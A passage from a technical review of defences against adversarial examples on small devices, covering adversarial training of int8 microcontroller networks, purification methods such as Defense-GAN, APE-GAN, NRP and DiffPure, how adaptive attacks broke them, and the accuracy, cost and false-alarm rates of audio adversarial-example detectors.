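| Ordinary | 87.5 / 91.0 / 97.0 | 9.8 / 2.2 / 9.5 | 5.6 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6 / 82.9 / 95.0 | 65.7 / 69.7 / 91.8 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 5.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 / 74.8 / 97.4 | 8.2 / 2.3 / 10.4 | 4.0 / 0.5 / 7.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 / 78.5 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 81.4 / 76.9 | 18.0 / 42.6 / 29.5 |

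Defensive distillation looks strong under AutoAttack and useless under Carlini–Wagner, and the perturbation sizes support the Carlini–Wagner result. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.26 to fool the distilled network, the same as for the ordinary one. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary, needed 0.09 for the distilled network and 0.08 for the ordinary one. Distillation had hardly moved the boundaries, so AutoAttack missed perturbations that would have fooled the network, apparently because of gradient masking.

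PGD training moved the network's decision boundaries farther from the images. The average change that DeepFool needed rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10, from 0.22 to 2.80 on person detection and from 0.80 to 1.73 on the coffee images. Carlini–Wagner still fooled the network on most images, but its perturbations were at least about twice as large as before. Costa and Pinto judged Sinkhorn adversarial training, a variant that trains the network to represent an altered image more like the original, to be slightly better. Its accuracy on unaltered images was within about a percentage point of PGD training's.

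Accuracy under an attack without a fixed budget means little unless the perturbation size is reported with it. DeepFool images left the ordinary int8 CIFAR-10 network with 78.4% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with only 43.4%, which makes PGD training look harmful. However, DeepFool's changes against the ordinary network were so small that rounding undid many of them. Against the PGD-trained network, it had to make changes five times as large, which survived rounding, so the attack transferred better.

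The AutoAttack figures need the same caution. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's changes had an average L2 size of 0.17, about a tenth of the 1.74 that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The small int8 network scored 73.2%, but it would probably score far lower under the full budget. Its score therefore doesn't mean it is more robust than the much larger network by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy under that budget. The person detector's accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack (81.4%) than without an attack (78.5%), so the two tests presumably used different sets of pictures.

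Ensemble training gave almost no protection against either attack, and it lowered the person detector's ordinary accuracy by 16 points. Costa and Pinto think it would work better with examples from attacks stronger than FGSM.

PGD training also added little where quantisation was already hindering the attack. The L-infinity version of Square, which uses only the model's scores, left the ordinary int8 CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 79.0%. GeoDA, which uses only labels, reduced both to 13.0%, but its average perturbation grew from 2.08 on the ordinary network to 5.12 on the PGD-trained one. Spread evenly, a perturbation of 5.12 would change every colour value by about 24 levels, which people would notice.

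Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works in floating point also works after conversion to int8, but that none of the four defences stops adversarial examples from transferring between the floating-point and int8 networks. The conversion barely lowered the defended networks' accuracy. PGD training lowered the floating-point CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 82.2%, and the int8 version scored 81.8%.

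The researchers also tested two defences that clean the input instead of changing the model. With Feature Squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, the int8 networks had accuracies of 70.6%, 95.3% and 14.4% under AutoAttack. With Pixel Defend, which rebuilds the image with a generative network, the CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 55.2%. These figures are not comparable with those for the training defences, because the researchers reused adversarial examples made for the undefended networks. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step could have taken it into account when making the examples.

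Training defences add no computation on the device, but Feature Squeezing and Pixel Defend do. Feature Squeezing suits a microcontroller only if the chip has hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic, mainly because of the smoothing. Pixel Defend's network has more than two million weights, which take up two megabytes even at int8, and Costa and Pinto consider this too large for these chips. They propose combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with Feature Squeezing and expect the added overhead to be small, but they did not measure it.

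Huckelberry and colleagues object that Costa and Pinto only applied existing attacks and didn't look for weaknesses specific to the hardware. The perturbation budget is a more basic gap. A manufacturer deciding whether a person detector should lose 12 points of accuracy on ordinary images needs to know how much protection it gains at 8/255 against an attacker who has extracted the int8 file that every unit shares and trained an attack against it.

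## Can a device clean or screen its inputs?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which PGD training with a budget of only two levels lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 64%. A manufacturer can instead leave the classifier unchanged and clean or screen its inputs. Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the input reaches the classifier, while detection tries to recognise and reject altered inputs. Both can protect a model that somebody else trained, such as a face recogniser bought from a supplier.

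### Searching for the nearest generated image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, purify an image by replacing it with one that a GAN could have made. They train the GAN on unaltered images. To classify an input x, the program searches for the vector z from which the generator G makes the picture closest to x:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2.$$

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x.

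In a toy example, the generator can make only "images" of two equal pixels, and the clean image is (0.7, 0.7). If an attacker changes it to (0.9, 0.5), the closest image the generator can make is (0.7, 0.7), so the perturbation disappears. If the attacker changes it to (0.9, 0.9), the generator can reproduce the altered image exactly, and purification does nothing. Defense-GAN therefore relies on the classifier not being fooled by perturbations that the generator can reproduce.

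The search starts from a random z and takes L gradient steps. It can get stuck on a poor match, so the program runs it from R random starting points and keeps the best result. With 100 steps per search, one classifier correctly labeled 70.4% of unaltered MNIST digits with a single start and 98.1% with ten.

More steps also help at first, but too many reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. With ten starts, accuracy under a black-box FGSM attack rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose throughout. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't easily choose the best number of steps.

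Samangouei and colleagues used 200 steps and ten starts in their main tests. Their white-box attacks, all untargeted, were FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and Carlini–Wagner. Four MNIST classifiers scored between 1.7% and 33.1% without the defence and between 91.6% and 98.9% with it. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, classifiers under the Carlini–Wagner attack identified a person's gender correctly 75% to 82% of the time with the defence and about 5% without it.

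The paper's results also show a warning sign of gradient masking, because the better-informed attack did worse. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, Classifier A scored 98.8% on MNIST under white-box FGSM, but 91% to 93% when the attacker had only a surrogate trained on the classifier's labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it scored 87.9% under the white-box attack and 48% to 59% under the surrogate attack, with the same budget.

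### How the search hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified the reason. A white-box attacker has to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps of the search, which can shrink or enlarge it so much that it no longer gives a useful direction. If each step shrank the gradient by 5%, only about 0.004% of it would be left at the end, while 5% growth at each step would enlarge it about 17,000-fold.

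Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three forms and a way round each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which also masks gradients in int8 models. The attacker runs the defence normally but replaces the awkward operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), generalises the straight-through estimator.
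- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, using the same expectation over transformation that prepares eyeglasses for different lighting.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops such as Defense-GAN's search. The attacker can avoid the loop by rewriting the problem in terms of z.

To attack Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first searched for a vector z whose image looked like the original digit but got the wrong label. They found one every time, in less than a minute per image. The average L2 perturbation was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. Images that the generator can make may therefore be adversarial themselves, like (0.9, 0.9) in the toy example, and even a perfect search by the defense would return them unchanged.

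But the real search is imperfect, and it often moved these images to a slightly different picture that the classifier labelled correctly. So Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA, computing the gradient as if the search returned its input unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 55%, with L2 perturbations of up to about 4.0. Defense-GAN's remaining accuracy came from errors in its search, which are a weak basis for a defence.

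Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, removed most of what was left in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched for a vector z, but added small random changes to each generated picture and maximised the average error:

$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[L\big(f(G(z)+\sigma\tau/\|\tau\|_2),\,y\big)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|G(z)-x\|_2 \le 4.0.$$

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label, τ random noise and σ its size. A picture that scores well under this objective is surrounded by others that also fool the classifier, so the attack still works if Defense-GAN's search ends on a slightly different picture. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, and 5% with those Samangouei and colleagues recommended. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore describes Defense-GAN as broken.

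### What an adaptive test requires

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets them know. Samangouei and colleagues tried to attack their own defence by tracing the gradient through its search and giving the attacker the search's random starting points. But a failed attack may only show that the attack was badly suited to the defence.

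Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. They couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

Several of the broken defences would have appealed to a device maker because they need little computation. One paper had proposed cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colours, along with two more elaborate ways of rebuilding an image. Its strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The adaptive attacks cut accuracy under the strongest one to 0% and made the model give the attacker's chosen label every time. A camera that already compresses its frames therefore can't rely on that compression for protection.

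PixelDefend, which Costa and Pinto tested on microcontroller networks, also failed. The original PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 9%.

Some checks can reveal a failed attack without requiring a new one. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and a white-box attack should beat a black-box one. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the success rate should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. According to Athalye and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack in the Defense-GAN paper had no limit on the L2 size of its changes but fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.

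The measured accuracy also depends on how an evaluator combines several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 51 to 100. The model's accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who tries both on each image. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack, and repeating the adaptive test whenever the defence changes.

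### Purifiers that need only one pass

Defense-GAN's search is slow, and other purifiers replace it with a network that cleans an image in a single pass. APE-GAN (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) is nearly AdvGAN in reverse, with a generator that takes an adversarial example and outputs a cleaned image. Shen and colleagues train it on pairs of FGSM examples and their originals, using one loss for pixel differences and another from a discriminator that compares cleaned images with real ones.

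The table shows error rates (%) for examples made against each undefended classifier, before and after APE-GAN cleaned them.

| Input | MNIST, before / after | CIFAR-10, before / after | ImageNet, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.8 / 1.2 | 9.9 / 10.3 | 22.9 / 24.0 |
| FGSM | 96.3 / 2.8 | 77.8 / 26.4 | 72.9 / 40.1 |
| JSMA | 97.8 / 38.6 | 94.1 / 38.3 | 98.7 / 45.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 30.5 | 99.7 / 26.1 |

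APE-GAN barely reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and it removes attacks it wasn't trained on, provided the attacker doesn't account for it. Some of these attacks were already fragile, and Shen and colleagues stored the examples as floating-point numbers because rounding them to 256 levels seriously degraded them. Cleaning was also less effective against larger perturbations. On MNIST, raising the FGSM budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error rate after cleaning from 2.8% to 21.0%.

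The same year, Carlini and Wagner reported in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) that an existing attack defeated APE-GAN with 100% success and needed no modification. A one-pass purifier followed by a classifier is a longer network, and gradients pass through it easily. An attacker could also train a generator against the purifier and classifier together, in place of AdvGAN's target model. The attacker would need to run the purifier only during training, while the device would have to run it on every input.

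The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), by Naseer and colleagues, trains on harder examples. In each round:

1. A gradient attack changes a clean image x to disrupt its features in a fixed VGG network. Like the generators LTP and BIA, it ignores the labels, and the resulting image x′ tends to fool other networks too.
2. The purifier P cleans x′, and its weights change to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.
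3. A discriminator trains to tell the cleaned images from the originals.

The purifier's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda\,\big|F(x)-F(P(x'))\big| + \gamma\,\|P(x')-x\|_2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{real}},$$

where F gives the VGG features, the first term is their mean absolute difference, and L_real comes from the discriminator. The weights λ, γ and α are 1, 0.01 and 0.005. Without the feature term, training didn't converge to a useful purifier. The designers also left out the direct link from input to output that many image-restoration networks have, because it could carry the perturbation straight through.

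Naseer and colleagues trained NRP without labels on 25,000 photographs and used it to protect models for classification, object detection and segmentation. In their best-known result, an ensemble attack designed to transfer between networks succeeded 82.6% of the time against the best earlier defence and 31.9% of the time against NRP. This is useful evidence about an attacker who has never seen the device, but it doesn't cover one who has extracted the purifier.

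Stronger transfer attacks have since reduced NRP's advantage. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) trains auto-encoders, which are generators without a discriminator, to produce perturbations from only a few images. It reports that these perturbations, though not tailored to NRP, consistently fool convolutional networks and vision transformers protected by it more often than earlier methods do.

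### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. It first adds random noise to the input, enough to drown out the perturbation, then runs the model's denoising steps to recover a clean picture. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is random noise and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the program adds more of it. At a_t = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of eight levels amounts to about 0.06 on this scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

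Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes details that the classifier needs, and the diffusion model may fill them in wrongly. A coordinated perturbation can also survive the noise, much as it survives rounding.

DiffPure has two of the three sources of obfuscated gradients, randomness and a long loop. Its inventors reported that it was more accurate under AutoAttack than adversarially trained networks. Re-evaluations from 2023 onwards found considerably lower accuracy when the attacker used better gradients through the denoising steps and averaged them over many random runs. Such an attack takes a lot of computation, but Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attacker down doesn't make a model more robust.

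The 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes both NRP and DiffPure, but its attacks come from other networks and don't account for the purifier. The benchmark can therefore rank the two against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, but measuring how well they work against one who does requires adaptive tests.

### Detecting altered speech

Detectors for keyword spotters often rely on adversarial examples being fragile. Mild compression shouldn't change the label of a genuine "stop", but it may disturb a perturbation that barely turned "yes" into "stop".

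Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, make six processed versions of each recording. Four are compressed (as MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus), one is filtered to keep only the pitches of speech, and one is shifted between stereo channels and stretched by 1%. The keyword spotter labels the original and all six versions. Each version whose label differs from the original's counts as a vote that the recording is adversarial. On the training data, a threshold of two votes gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

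Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, add random noise to a recording and make the noise louder step by step until the label changes. They treat the recording as suspicious if little noise is enough. They do this once with noise across all pitches and once in each of four separate bands, then combine the five scores with a set of decision trees.

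Both papers report precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected). The false-alarm rates below are calculated from these figures and the number of ordinary recordings in each test.

| Detector | Precision (%) | Attacks detected (%) | False alarms on ordinary recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-band filter alone | 97.3 | 40.6 | 1.1 |
| Speex compression alone | 93.7 | 88.5 | 5.9 |
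| Six methods, three votes needed | 96.1 | 88.1 | 3.6 |
| Six methods, two votes needed | 93.5 | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Noise flooding, five scores | 91.8 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

The ensembles improve only slightly on Speex, a format built for voice calls. The only detector with a false-alarm rate near 1% misses most attacks.

All of these results come from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which did not account for detectors. Like DeepFool, it stops at the first success, so compression or noise can probably change the label easily. A perturbation from FAPG might give the wrong label a larger lead and so be harder to detect, but neither paper tests a generator.

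An adaptive attacker would include the detector in the search. The genetic algorithm could score each candidate by the target word's average probability across the unprocessed recording, its six processed versions and a few noisy copies. It would then favour recordings that keep the wrong label in every version. The attacker could also train a generator to produce such recordings, using BPDA for the compression formats. These attacks might need louder perturbations, which would be a benefit of the detectors, but only a test could show how much louder.

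Rajaratnam and Kalita acknowledge that their results don't show security against more complex attacks, and note that adaptive attacks on image classifiers have defeated ensembles of weak defences. Neither detector comes with a test against adaptive attacks, which would be needed to justify relying on it when the attacker owns the device.

### What cleaning costs on a device

Ordinary classification takes one pass through the classifier, and the table shows what each method adds to that. Two of the settings are illustrative: 100 denoising steps for diffusion purification, and up to 20 volume levels in each of the five noise tests.

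| Method | Extra passes per input | Network that has to run |
|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN or NRP | 1 | purifier |
| Six-method audio ensemble | 6 | keyword spotter |
| Noise flooding | up to 100 | keyword spotter |
| Diffusion purification | 100 | diffusion model |
| Defense-GAN, 200 steps and ten starts | 2,000 forwards and 2,000 backwards | generator |

A single pass can still take a lot of computation if the purifier is bigger than the classifier. NRP, for example, contains a series of large blocks, each with more than 15 convolutional layers. On a microcontroller running a network with 250,000 weights, even a modest purifier could take up most of the time and memory.

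Defense-GAN took about 0.68 seconds to rebuild one 28-by-28-pixel image on an NVIDIA GTX TITAN X, a desktop graphics card, using 200 steps and ten starts. Using a single start reduced the time only to 0.54 seconds, because the card ran the ten starts in parallel. A small processor would have to run most of them one after another. Samangouei and colleagues consider these times acceptable for most applications, but 0.68 seconds is about 20 times too slow for live video.

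Many microcontrollers also have too little memory for the MNIST generator. One of its layers has 819,200 weights and takes up 0.8 megabytes in int8, which is more than their total memory. The search also needs gradients, which TensorFlow Lite models don't provide, so a developer would have to add software that the classifier doesn't use.

The audio ensemble is much closer to being practical. It runs the keyword spotter seven times, so classification takes about seven times the energy, plus the energy for compression. A device can reduce this by running the detector only after the spotter recognizes a command. This still protects against false commands, but not against a perturbation that hides a real one, because the detector would never run.

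A drawback of noise flooding is that it takes the most computation on ordinary speech, which makes up almost all of a device's input. The method adds noise until the label changes, which happens soon for most adversarial recordings, but ordinary speech withstands more noise.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a device makes 10,000 decisions a day and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If nobody attacks the device, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day.

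Now suppose one of the 10,000 inputs is adversarial and the detector catches 93.5% of attacks. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)q} = \frac{0.0001\times0.935}{0.0001\times0.935+0.9999\times0.01} \approx 0.9\%,$$

where π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate. More than 99 alarms in every hundred are false. The owner of a doorbell that sent them all as notifications would soon switch the detector off.

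The published audio detectors would do worse, raising about 630 and 790 false alarms a day at their false-positive rates of 6.3% and 7.9%. Their precision was more than 90% in tests where about half of the recordings were adversarial, but if only one input in 10,000 were an attack, noise flooding's precision would fall from 91.8% to about 0.1%.

A false alarm matters less if the response is mild. A voice assistant could ask the speaker to repeat the command, and a doorbell could save the frame for later analysis. Rejecting the input outright is riskier. A doorbell that discards suspicious frames would ignore some real visitors, and an attacker could hide by triggering the detector.

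Requiring several alarms in a row also reduces false alarms, but successive frames look alike, so an odd hat or a reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Three in a row are therefore likely to occur more often than the once in a million sets of three expected if false alarms were independent.

To limit false alarms to one a day, the device would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Neither audio test could confirm this, because each used only 900 ordinary recordings. Even with no false alarms in 900 recordings, the true rate could be as high as about 0.33%, or 33 a day. Confirming 0.01% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 30,000 ordinary recordings made in the kinds of rooms where people will use the device, with no false alarms.
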